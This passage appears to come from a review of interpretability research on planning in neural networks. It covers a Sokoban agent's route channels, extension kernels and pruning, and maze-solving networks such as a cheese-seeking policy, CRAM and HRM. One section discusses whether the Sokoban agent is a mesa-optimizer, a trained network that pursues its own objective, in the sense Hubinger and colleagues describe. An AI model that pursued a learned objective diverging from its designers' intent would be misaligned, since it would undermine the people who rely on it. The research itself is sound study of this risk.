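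They also ran a harder test on 200 levels like those with the corridor, none of which the agent solves without thinking steps. In one version, they edited only the agent's path by adding a vector for "the agent will step into the corridor" at the entrance. In layer 2, this edit often made the agent push the blocking box aside and solve the level. Editing the box's route worked no better than random vectors in layer 2, but it worked well in layer 3. A change to the planned path in one layer can thus alter a planned push elsewhere, as expected if the agent checks its plans against one another. This effect is hard to explain if the arrows only record a decision the network has already made.

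To find out when plans appear in training, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two labels and how many more medium-difficulty levels out of 1,000 the agent solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together, and the agent reliably benefited from thinking only once the probes could read the labels well. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve early in training and any two of them would show a similar correlation.

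### Other networks and another game

The agent suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the shape of the board and it repeats its computation. Bush and colleagues repeated parts of the study on networks without one or both of these features. A version with nine layers and one tick solved 94.2% of unseen levels. Probes found box plans in layers 6 to 8. They read the plans slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but editing the plans worked much better in layer 6. The later layers may hold a copy of the plan that has less influence on the agent's behaviour.

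They also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory from one step to the next, with 24 blocks that each had their own weights. Probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10 and probes for agent moves until about layer 16, as if the network settled the box routes before the agent's path. The network had a working plan by layer 10 in two of the four levels they illustrated. Steering worked very well in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a network can refine a plan over its layers without reusing weights. NicholasKees and janus had raised the lack of weight reuse as a difficulty for transformers.

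In Mini PacMan, where an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, the original probes found little. Bush and colleagues tried other labels and had some success with one that covers only the agent's next 16 moves. The decoded paths led to nearby pills or to ghosts that the agent could eat, and large parts of these paths changed from step to step. The researchers call their labels "mere correlates" of whatever the agent plans with, and they reported no edits for this game. In Sokoban they had guessed the right labels from the rules. If they had guessed wrong, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

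Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, show how much depends on this guess. They gave AI research systems the trained Sokoban agent, asked whether it plans, withheld the published findings, and scored how many of 11 findings each system recovered. Their own system recovered 8.33 on average (76%). It did better on the probing results than on the edits, and it missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, which Du and Chung attribute partly to unsuitable probe targets chosen early on. This gives the original study only limited support because the scoring rewards agreement with it, Chung is an author of both papers, and the AI models' training data may have included the 2025 paper.

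### A plan, but perhaps not a search

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve, instead of hand-built ones. A probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations more carefully, making the smallest change that raised the probe's reading for the new direction to a set level, rather than adding a fixed vector. They set the readings for the other directions to zero.

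The box moved in the edited direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box against a wall from which it could never reach a target. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The failures may mean that the agent checks the consequences of a push. Taufeeque and colleagues instead suggest that the edits failed because they changed only one square and the plan stored at the other squares contradicted the change.

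Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases, compared with 90% or more in the hand-built levels of Bush and colleagues. The difference in levels probably explains much of this gap. In the hand-built levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the choice between them doesn't affect the rest of the plan. In an ordinary level, the planned pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent follows its stored path mainly when the box plan doesn't determine the next move.

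When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the inferior plan they had imposed and formed a better one, so it does not simply carry out whatever plan its memory contains. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once, no mechanism that compares plans, and no value estimate for each plan. Some probes did predict the value of the whole position, but their predictions may only have reflected the number of squares the agent was going to cross, since each step slightly reduces the reward. The benefit of thinking steps also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. Multi-step heuristics, which they could not rule out, would explain a plan that has a causal effect and improves with time.

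The two groups largely agree on the observations but differ on what counts as evaluation. Bush and colleagues count discarding an unworkable route as evaluation, while Taufeeque and colleagues looked for predicted values and a comparison between plans. In Sokoban, a method that discards unworkable routes until a workable one remains could solve many levels without predicting values. It would resemble the elimination methods that pass some tests for search and fail others.

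The probes make rival plans hard to see. They are trained on labels taken from what the agent eventually did, so they learn to detect the plan it followed, and detecting a route that the agent considered and rejected counts as an error. The probe of Bush and colleagues also gives each square a single label. If the agent represented two routes for the same box, one leaving its square to the left and the other to the right, the probe would show only the stronger one. Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed the weights to look for such rivals without choosing labels in advance. They identified channels that hold the plans, kernels that extend them and a winner-takes-all mechanism that selects between them.

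## The Sokoban agent's planning algorithm read from its weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, read the weights of the agent their group had probed a year earlier, looking for the rival routes that probes could miss. A finding about activations may hold only for the boards tested, but the weights are the same on every board. If a kernel (a small pattern of weights in a convolutional layer) copies a value from each square to the square on its right, it does so in every level the agent plays.

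The effect of the copied value still depends on what else the network adds at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore used the weights to form hypotheses, then altered activations or weights to see whether the agent behaved as predicted.

Studying the weights also changed how Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent. In 2024, they leaned towards thinking that it does not search. Their 2025 paper describes competing plans, a mechanism that selects between them, and something like a value for each plan, though its case for the value is the weakest of the three.

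### Channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the agent's channels and labeled 75. Twenty are box-movement channels, each active on the squares from which a box will later move in a particular direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mainly mark the targets, eight encode the next action, and 21 have no label.

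Because each direction has its own channels, "down" and "right" can both be active on one square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and later another box will cross it going down. A long-term channel represents the second move until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes over. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it won't.

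To check the channel labels, which were assigned by eye, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features, five describing the present board and 12 describing future moves. The correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels but still 0.40 for unlabeled channels, so this check separates the two groups less sharply than the labels suggest. The researchers regard the figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot capture plans that build up gradually or alternatives that the network drops.

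A second check tested whether the path channels carry the agent's plan from one step to the next. The researchers replaced the stored contents of a group of channels with what a fresh agent would hold after seeing only the previous board, which erases everything older but keeps the latest computation. Replacing the contents of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. Most of the agent's useful memory is therefore in the path channels, but not all of it.

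In the third check, a causal test, the researchers edited the channels on 10,000 recorded moves to try to make the agent take a different action, and counted how often it did.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Both kinds of movement channel | 88.1% |
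| Next-action channels (two groups of four) | 98.9% and 99.7% |

For boxes, the channels barely beat the probe, and the margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. The gain is much larger for the agent's own path, but the agent-movement score is still low. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to not filtering out cases where the agent is pushing a box, when these channels don't matter. The next-action channels feed the output almost directly, so their near-perfect scores are little evidence about planning.

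### Kernels that start and extend a route

Each layer updates its memory with four intermediate quantities, called gates. If *h* is the layer's hidden state (the 32 channels that other parts of the network read) and *c* is a second, internal memory, then at each tick

*c* = *f* · *c*(previous) + *i* · *j*

*h* = *o* · tanh(*c*)

where the layer computes *i*, *j*, *f* and *o* from the board, the layer below and its own previous *h*. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each quantity with its average to see which ones matter. Averaging *c* at the start of every step cost 21.28% of performance, and averaging *f* cost 2.66%. Averaging *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* left the agent unable to solve any level. The older contents of *c* are therefore fairly unimportant, and the kernels to study are those that read the board and *h*.

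The kernels that read the board start the plan. The encoder, which processes the board image, consists of two convolutions with no non-linear step between them, so it can merge with the kernel that follows into a single 9 × 9 pattern showing how each nearby square affects a channel. For the box-movement channels, these patterns activate squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction and squares leading up to a target. In the "down" channel, for example, a short segment appears from the box downwards and another just above the target.

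Other kernels then read the hidden state and lengthen the segments. Linear extension kernels carry activation one square further in the same direction, with separate kernels for going forward from a box and backward from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can go round a corner. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

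Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as a transition model, a representation of what each action does. Pushing a box down moves it one square down, and the "down" kernels likewise shift activation one square down. Tamar's value iteration network had a similar local update, but its designers built in the loop and the maximum, while the Sokoban agent learned its extension rules from rewards alone.

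On their own, the kernels would also extend activation straight through targets and into boxes. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this by adding negative values on those squares.

The agent has to stand behind a box to push it along its route. For a downward push, the network copies the box's "down" channel into an agent "down" channel, shifted one square up. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and a pooling operation spreads that move across the whole map, where the output layers read it.

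### Two equal routes, tick by tick

In this example, a box has to go three squares down and three squares right, around a 2 × 2 block of wall. The floor outside the grid is free, so the agent can get behind the box. The arrows show which channel each route needs on each square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: ↓ or → | → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
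| Row 3 | ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| Row 4 | → | → | → | target |

Both routes take six pushes and compete only on the box's own square, where the network must choose between "down" and "right". Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with this kind of tie and followed one box-down and one box-right channel in the second layer. They number the ticks of each step from 0 to 2.

| Time | State of the two channels |
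|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Parts of both routes are visible, put there by the encoder. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square. |
| Step 0, tick 2 to step 1, tick 1 | The segments grow from both ends. Linear kernels lengthen them and turn kernels take them round the corners. |
| Step 1, tick 2 | "Down" prevails on the box's square. |
| Step 2, tick 1 | The routes stop growing. "Right, then down" fades during steps 1 and 2. |

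In the grid above, the "down" segment would extend from the box towards row 3 while a "right" segment extends back from the target along row 4. Once they meet in the bottom left corner, the turn kernel supports both, because a box that moves down from row 3 arrives on a square where "right" is active. The same happens at the top right corner for the other route.

Directions compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. The kernels between the short-term channels give each direction a positive weight to itself and negative weights to the others, so on every tick the stronger direction grows and the weaker ones shrink. Combined with a sigmoid, which squashes large and small values towards fixed limits, this approximately picks the maximum. When "down" and "right" are tied, "down" wins regardless of the level because it reinforces itself slightly more.

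To test this explanation, the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. The losing route was therefore a real candidate, and the network suppressed it before the output softmax introduced any competition. The level was built to contain a tie, so the test does not show how often two complete routes for one box coexist in ordinary play.

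The long-term channels are not part of the competition between directions for the next few moves, so a square can store a plan for later while those directions compete there.

### How stable the mechanism is

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more agents trained from different random starts. They used an automatic method that labelled a channel as a path channel if it predicted moves in one direction with an AUC above 0.95. Each new agent had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, including both short-term and long-term channels. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had the full winner-takes-all pattern, with positive weights within a direction and negative or weaker weights between directions. The labelling method is rough, since its box and agent labels matched the manual ones on the original agent with an F1 of 73.7%, but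 training seems to reach this solution reliably. All five agents share one architecture, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn something else.

The researchers also tracked the winner-takes-all weights through training, using the measure

(*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|)

where *self* is the average weight within a direction and *cross* is the average weight between directions. The measure went from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, under 1% of the total of 2 billion. The jump looks more abrupt than the change in the weights was. The measure equals +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, so weights of 0.01 and −0.01 score as high as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The weights were near zero at the start and went on growing long after 19 million steps. Still, the signs settled early, within the period in which Bush and colleagues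 saw plans become readable in their own agent.

### Pruning a route that fails

The extension kernels also remove bad routes. When a route runs along a corridor into a wall, the channels become negative at the wall. The backward kernel, which in a good plan carries positive activation from a target towards the box, now carries the negative value from the wall towards the box. The route therefore fades from its last square backwards. If a route has a bad start, the forward kernel spreads the negative value towards its end.

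*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides from a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows this in a long-term "right" channel of the third layer, between steps 5 and 9 of one level. When the researchers removed the negative activations, the agent ignored the wall. Across many cases, they also flipped the sign of a negative activation and checked whether the neighbouring square of the plan still lost strength. The intervention worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the gap to other functions of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and helping to prevent deadlocks, and expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure.

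An ordinary search program backtracks to a stored branching point, but the agent stores none. Taufeeque and colleagues' ICLR 2026 abstract describes the agent's backtracking as pruning the last few steps of a plan so that an alternative can emerge. This gives a mechanism for the disappearing routes in Bush and colleagues' pictures, although a purely local rule might also have erased them. The agent's rule is local too, but repeating it carries information about a dead end back to squares several moves earlier, so the choice at the box can depend on something far away.

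### Longer routes and weaker signals

The mechanism should also fail on long routes if each extension passes on slightly less activation than it receives, because the routes would fade before they connect. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards (an 8 × 8 playing area inside a border of wall). Taufeeque and colleagues ran it on larger boards, replacing the output layers, which accept only the original size, with a small probe. The agent failed a zig-zag level on any board bigger than 15 × 15. It solved a second level, which requires backtracking, at 20 × 20 but failed it at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. In the large levels, the activations decayed as the route grew and could not spread beyond 10 to 15 squares.

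The researchers then multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. Without retraining, the agent now solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and the backtracking level at 40 × 40. The weights therefore already contained the knowledge needed for the longer routes, and only signal strength had limited the agent. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

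At a larger scaling factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. A toy calculation suggests why. If each square passes on 0.8 of its activation, then 0.8^15 ≈ 0.04 remains after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 raises the fraction passed on to 0.96, which leaves 0.54. Scaling by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so activation grows along every route, including wrong ones, until it reaches its ceiling, and the negative values that should prune bad routes have too little effect.

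### Whether path activations are values

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work like a value function, the part of a planning algorithm that scores how good an outcome is. The activations accumulate positive evidence from targets and negative evidence from obstacles along a route, and they determine which route the network keeps. The unlabelled channels, which the researchers treat as heuristics, can influence this choice by strengthening or weakening a route.

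This meets one important condition for a selection circuit that takes part in search, since the strengths being compared depend on where the candidates lead. But the strengths don't account for the length of a route. The agent's training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so the shorter of two routes that both finish the level earns more reward. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the activations reflect this in a level with routes of length 7 and 13. They wrote both routes into the agent's starting memory, each with its last two squares missing. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the short route won.

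The Sokoban agent chooses the route that connects soonest and most strongly. Activation moves one square per convolution, so a shorter route normally connects first, and the agent usually picks short routes without representing their length. Its initial memory can still lead it to choose a longer route, and six unnecessary pushes would reduce its reward by 0.6. A network that performed value iteration would choose the shorter route whatever its initial memory. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target worth 1 is worth 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 over seven moves and 0.9^12 ≈ 0.28 over thirteen.

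Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the activations do not capture plan length at all. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because they gave the agent both routes nearly complete. Activations fade as the agent builds a long route on a large board, much as they would under a discount, so a route that the agent had extended by itself over 13 squares might have had weaker activations. The safer conclusion is that any trace of length in the activations was too weak to determine which route won.

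The network estimates value in the ordinary sense with its value head, which is trained to predict future reward. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this head probably counts active squares in the path channels. The count would combine the planned moves of all the boxes, so it would estimate the value of the whole plan without ranking two routes for one box.

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk given before the project had results, Garriga-Alonso guessed that the network would hold candidate plans along with evaluations of how good they are, and hoped that probes could detect these. The network does hold candidate plans, but it has no separate evaluations of them. One number on each square encodes both that the route goes this way and how strong the route is. Taufeeque and colleagues seem to have moved towards a weaker claim. Their slides credit the agent with "sort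 of a value function", but the abstract published at ICLR does not mention one and refers instead to a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

### A learned optimizer or a race

The group also claims, more boldly, that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on its own objective. *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 forum post about the agent's habit of walking in circles, presented the agent as the first clear-cut example for study. The 2025 paper goes further and claims to settle the existence of "agentic" mesa-optimizers, because the group can point to the planning process and the learned value function. On this view, the missing step penalty is a small, harmless case of the wrong objective that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

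Before the weight analysis existed, a commenter on the 2024 post raised the main difficulty. They asked what evidence showed that the agent used extra time to search, as the definition requires, and not just to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The weight analysis partly answers this. During the extra ticks, the same kernels extend routes, cancel them at obstacles and let one route suppress another, which is much closer to search than "more complex features" suggests.

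The part of the objection about the objective is harder to answer. The agent's algorithm can be described as a race in which activation spreads from boxes and targets by fixed local rules, and the first route to connect suppresses the others. No step scores a finished plan against an objective, and in the example with two routes, the agent made its choice at the box two ticks before the routes stopped growing. Water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit by the shortest channel first, without being an optimizer.

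A race would also explain why the agent is greedy by default. *Pacing outside the box* reports that, on levels the agent solves only when given six thinking steps, the extra time made it much slower to place the first three boxes but hardly changed when it placed the fourth. Without that time, it places the early boxes quickly and can then no longer solve the level. If the first route to connect wins, nearby boxes and targets connect first, and the agent can adopt a longer route only after pruning removes the shorter one.

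Several of the agent's channels mark the targets, and routes draw their positive activation from there, so the agent represents its goal, contrary to the race account. Obstacles also let it reject a route because of where the route ends, whereas water spreading through a maze has to get there first. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier maze network that led to the Sokoban work, calls that network technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points, which it does by spreading positive and negative "paint" through the maze. The post adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to be of much use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban agent qualifies more clearly, because it also lets rival routes compete and schedules moves for different times. A stronger test would be to write a false target into the target channels.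 If the agent planned a route to it, that would show that the planner uses a separate representation of the goal.

The analysis of the weights best explains how the agent finds a route for one box. It has gaps in explaining how the agent handles boxes that get in one another's way, which is the main reason Sokoban is hard. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, as it does when it moves box 1 part of the way, then box 2, then box 1 again to save distance. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan wins, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. The unlabelled channels appear to matter more on difficult levels. If the agent compares whole solutions, as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would, the mechanism is in the part of the network that nobody has yet explained.

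## What has been found inside maze-solving networks

Unlike Sokoban, a maze has no boxes to push, so a network only has to find a route from the start to the goal. Many mazes used in research have just one route, which a network can find without comparing alternatives. The evidence about maze networks is also thinner than for the Sokoban agent. Some studies decode information from the activations and some intervene on them, while others only observe the network as it settles on an answer.

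### A goal that researchers can move

The Sokoban work left open what would happen if someone wrote a false target into the agent's target channels. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran a similar test on a maze network. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

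Mini and colleagues first studied this behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. If the network compared the two routes, its choice would depend on steps, since walls can make a nearby square a long walk away. The result looks more like a heuristic that favours cheese when it is nearby in the image.

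In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels are active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They also picked a location and set the activation there in one channel to a high value. This changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but the network often went to that location instead of to the real cheese.

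The redirection was only partial, and it worked best for squares close to the path to the top right corner, where the network tends to go anyway. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too.

These interventions are good evidence that the network represents the location of a goal and uses it to choose moves, but not that it compares routes. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path leads to any square, and at a decision square the network chooses between two goals. Mini and colleagues did not study how the network gets from a goal location to the next move.

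### A map of the maze

Transformers can also learn to solve mazes written as text. The input lists the pairs of connected cells, followed by the start and the target, and the network writes the path one cell at a time. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) is an early study of such networks. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of this line of work. Linear probes can recover the maze's connections from the network's state at a single token. The vectors for the cells reflect their positions on the grid, and certain attention heads, called "adjacency heads", follow the maze's connections.

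The evidence so far comes from decoding. For causal evidence, Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spies and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Li and colleagues, the study showed that the transformers build a causal model of the maze, meaning that the map affects what the network does.

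Their summary mentions no future path or rejected branch. Any method of solving a maze needs a map, and an attention head that finds adjacent cells supplies only the permitted next steps. By contrast, the small transformer that worked up trees from the goal had partial paths in its activations, and its answers depended on them. To test whether a maze transformer uses its map to plan, an experimenter could remove one distant connection from the map and check whether the model's choice at the current fork changes.

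### Solving a maze by filling dead ends

A network with a map and a goal can find the route without considering candidate routes. In the maze below, S is the start, G is the goal and the other letters are open cells, except y and z, which are walls for now.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | S | a | b | c | d |
| Row 2 | wall | e | wall | wall | y (wall) |
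| Row 3 | x | f | h | G | z (wall) |

Dead-end filling closes every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except S and G, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first round closes d and x. That leaves c with one open neighbour, so the second round closes c, and the third closes b. The remaining open cells, S, a, e, f, h and G, form the route.

Dead-end filling is iterative, works on the whole maze in parallel, and carries information from far away, since b closes only because d is a dead end. Given more rounds, such a network would handle longer dead ends, much as the Sokoban agent handled longer corridors with more thinking time. But dead-end filling does not represent routes or assign values. It only marks each cell as open or closed, and the cells left open form the right path.

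Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, found this procedure in a network's learned weights. Their model, CRAM, sets each cell of a 30 × 30 maze to "on" or "off". It learns an energy for each state of a single cell and for each combination of states in two touching cells, including diagonal ones. These energies are the same everywhere in the maze, so the model has only 18 weights. The energy of the board is their sum over all cells and touching pairs. Training on solved mazes lowers the energy of each solution relative to boards that differ from it in one cell. To solve a new maze, CRAM starts with every open cell on and switches single cells whenever this lowers the board's energy.

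A simplified energy shows why this fills dead ends. Each cell that is on adds 3 to the energy, and each pair of neighbouring cells that are both on subtracts 2. Switching off the cell at a dead end removes 3 and adds back 2, so the energy falls by 1. Switching off a cell in the middle of a corridor removes 3 and adds back 4, so the energy rises by 1 and the cell stays on. In the example, the energy falls from 12 with every cell on to 8 with only the route on.

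The route is not the board with the lowest energy, though. The board with only S and G on has a simplified energy of 6, which is lower than the route's. With their learned weights, Hoover and colleagues also found that the empty board had lower energy than the solution in every maze they used for development. CRAM finds the route because it starts from a full board and stops when no single switch lowers the energy. It therefore lowers an explicit objective whose minimum is a wrong answer, which is a reason for caution about inferring a network's purpose from an objective found inside it.

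The learned weights solved all 1,000 test mazes after 0.13 seconds of training. A high score on mazes with a single route is therefore weak evidence of search. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that looped networks with as few as 9,000 parameters solve the same kind of maze with 98.9% to 99.9% accuracy.

### Tests that separate filling from search

Dead-end filling fails when a maze has loops. If y and z become open cells in the example, a second route runs from a through b, c, d, y and z to G. It takes seven moves from S, compared with five for the original route. Filling now closes x and stops, because every other cell has at least two open neighbours. Both routes remain, and the procedure cannot choose between them.

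Hoover and colleagues ran this test on Maze-Hard, a set of mazes with loops in which the network has to mark a shortest path. CRAM solved none of the 1,000 test mazes. They then added a hidden layer with one number *z* per open cell, which settles by repeating the update

*z*ᵢ = (sum of *z* over the open neighbours of *i*, plus 1 if *i* is the goal) / *m*

where *m* is a learned number greater than 4. The numbers are largest near the goal and shrink with each step away from it. With *m* = 5 in the example, the settled number at e is about 11 times the number at b, so the better move from a is to e.

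Each cell then forms its strongest link with the neighbour with the largest number, adjusted for a learned preference among directions. These links form a tree with the goal at its root, and the original 18 weights fill the dead ends of that tree. With 11 extra parameters, the model solved 999 of the 1,000 mazes in each of three training runs. It failed on the same maze every time, because a dead end of six cells ran alongside the path and its cells kept one another switched on.

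The extended model comes much closer to search. It has a value estimate for every cell, spreads those values out from the goal and prefers the better neighbour, much like the value iteration network that Tamar and colleagues built, although it adds up the neighbours' values where value iteration takes the maximum. Since the procedure is known in both versions, the two make different predictions that researchers could check in a network whose procedure is unknown:

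| Test on the example | Dead-end filling | Values that spread from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the dead end beyond d | b takes more rounds to close | The preference for e over b takes no longer to appear |
| Open y and z to make a loop | Both routes remain | e is preferred, so the shorter route wins |
| Move the goal to d after the network has settled | b and c stay closed and the old route dissolves | The values settle again, and b overtakes e |
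| Lower the number at e below the number at b | Impossible, as there are no such numbers | The choice at a switches to b |

The last test is the most informative because it intervenes on the comparison itself, but the loop test is much easier to run because it only needs different mazes.

### Hierarchical and recursive solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly on a puzzle. For up to 16 rounds, it updates a high-level state that changes slowly and a low-level state that changes more often. The Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative, works in a similar way. Hoover and colleagues list published accuracies on Maze-Hard of 74.5% for HRM and 85.3% for the Tiny Recursive Model. Dead-end filling alone scores zero on Maze-Hard, so these networks must do more than that.

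The scores may understate how well the networks find short routes. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, a maze in this set can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths. Only one counts as correct, so a network must also learn the rule for breaking ties.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) decoded HRM's states and intervened on them. They ran the published model on Maze-Hard and checked after each round whether its output contained a valid path from start to goal. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first round to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. This looks like a single correction rather than a step-by-step search. However, each round contains six updates of four transformer layers each, so a long computation could take place within the first two rounds without being detected by checks made only after each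 round.

Linear probes identified the cells on the shortest path with 98.2% accuracy at the first reading, when most routes were still broken. They were almost as accurate for open cells off the path. This does not show that the network considers and rejects those cells, because the probe can find them by elimination from the walls and the path. Probes also detected dead ends, but the researchers labelled these from the original maze. To show dead-end filling, a probe would have to detect cells that become dead ends during the computation, like c in the example. Probes for distance to the goal would bear directly on value estimates, but they gave no reliable result because the distances in the test data barely varied.

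Rodrigues and Kang then removed the directions that the probes had found. This harmed the network about as little as removing random directions did. The network may still use the information, since it may also store it along other directions.

Larger interventions had larger effects. Replacing the low-level state with the state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last round, when it cut the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the low-level state carries the unfinished path and that the high-level state matters mainly for the output. But probes could decode the walls perfectly from both states, so the swap replaced the maze's walls as well as any route. The drop in valid paths therefore shows that the low-level state matters, but doesn't establish that it holds a route. Swapping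 states between two mazes that differ in one distant wall would be a more precise test.

*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) intervened on HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model to test whether changes at one cell affect only nearby cells or also distant ones. It reports that influence shifts from local to global during the computation. Dead-end filling and spreading values would both produce something like this, since both repeat a local step until its effects reach across the maze.

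### Networks observed as they settle

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train a small version of HRM to walk to a goal while doors opened and closed. The two environments were a set of four connected rooms and a random maze. The agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and its paths were close to the shortest possible on average. In the four-room environment, dead-end filling alone is not enough to find the shortest way around a closed door, because the rooms form a loop.

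To find out whether the agent plans a whole path, Dang and Rawlinson measured how far its internal state moved during each decision. They compared a version whose state carried over from the previous step with one whose state started afresh. The carried-over state began closer to its final value, and it moved further when a door had just changed. They conclude that the state probably contains a path to the goal, which the agent reuses across steps.

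A state that contained only a map of the doors and walls would give the same result, because the map also stays nearly the same between steps and changes when a door opens or closes. Dang and Rawlinson did not decode a path or edit one. They also grouped doors that blocked the agent's way with doors that didn't, as they acknowledge. Separating the two would make a better test, since a stored route should change much more when a door on the route closes than when a door elsewhere does.

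A settled state may also be an incorrect plan. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked HRM's state as it solved Sudoku puzzles and found that it sometimes converged on a wrong answer and stayed there. The error averaged over many puzzles fell smoothly from round to round, but on a single hard puzzle it typically stayed flat for many rounds and then dropped to zero at once. The average therefore suggests a gradual refinement that individual puzzles don't show. They studied only Sudoku, so mazes may differ, but their result is a reason to look at single mazes as well as averages.

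*TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) trained a transformer to turn an image of an unsolved maze into an image of the solved one, with the route in red. The route stayed invisible for the first 68% of the transformation, then appeared along its whole length within the next 2%. Medeiros concludes from this that the network does not build the route piece by piece.

The training method may explain the sudden appearance, however. It teaches the network to change each pixel from its old colour to its new one at a constant rate, so a perfect network would redden the entire route evenly from the start. If a pixel counted as red once 70% of the change was complete, the whole route would appear at that moment. The network could still have traced the route cell by cell in its hidden layers, which Medeiros did not examine. Each maze also has only one route, so the network had no alternatives to compare.

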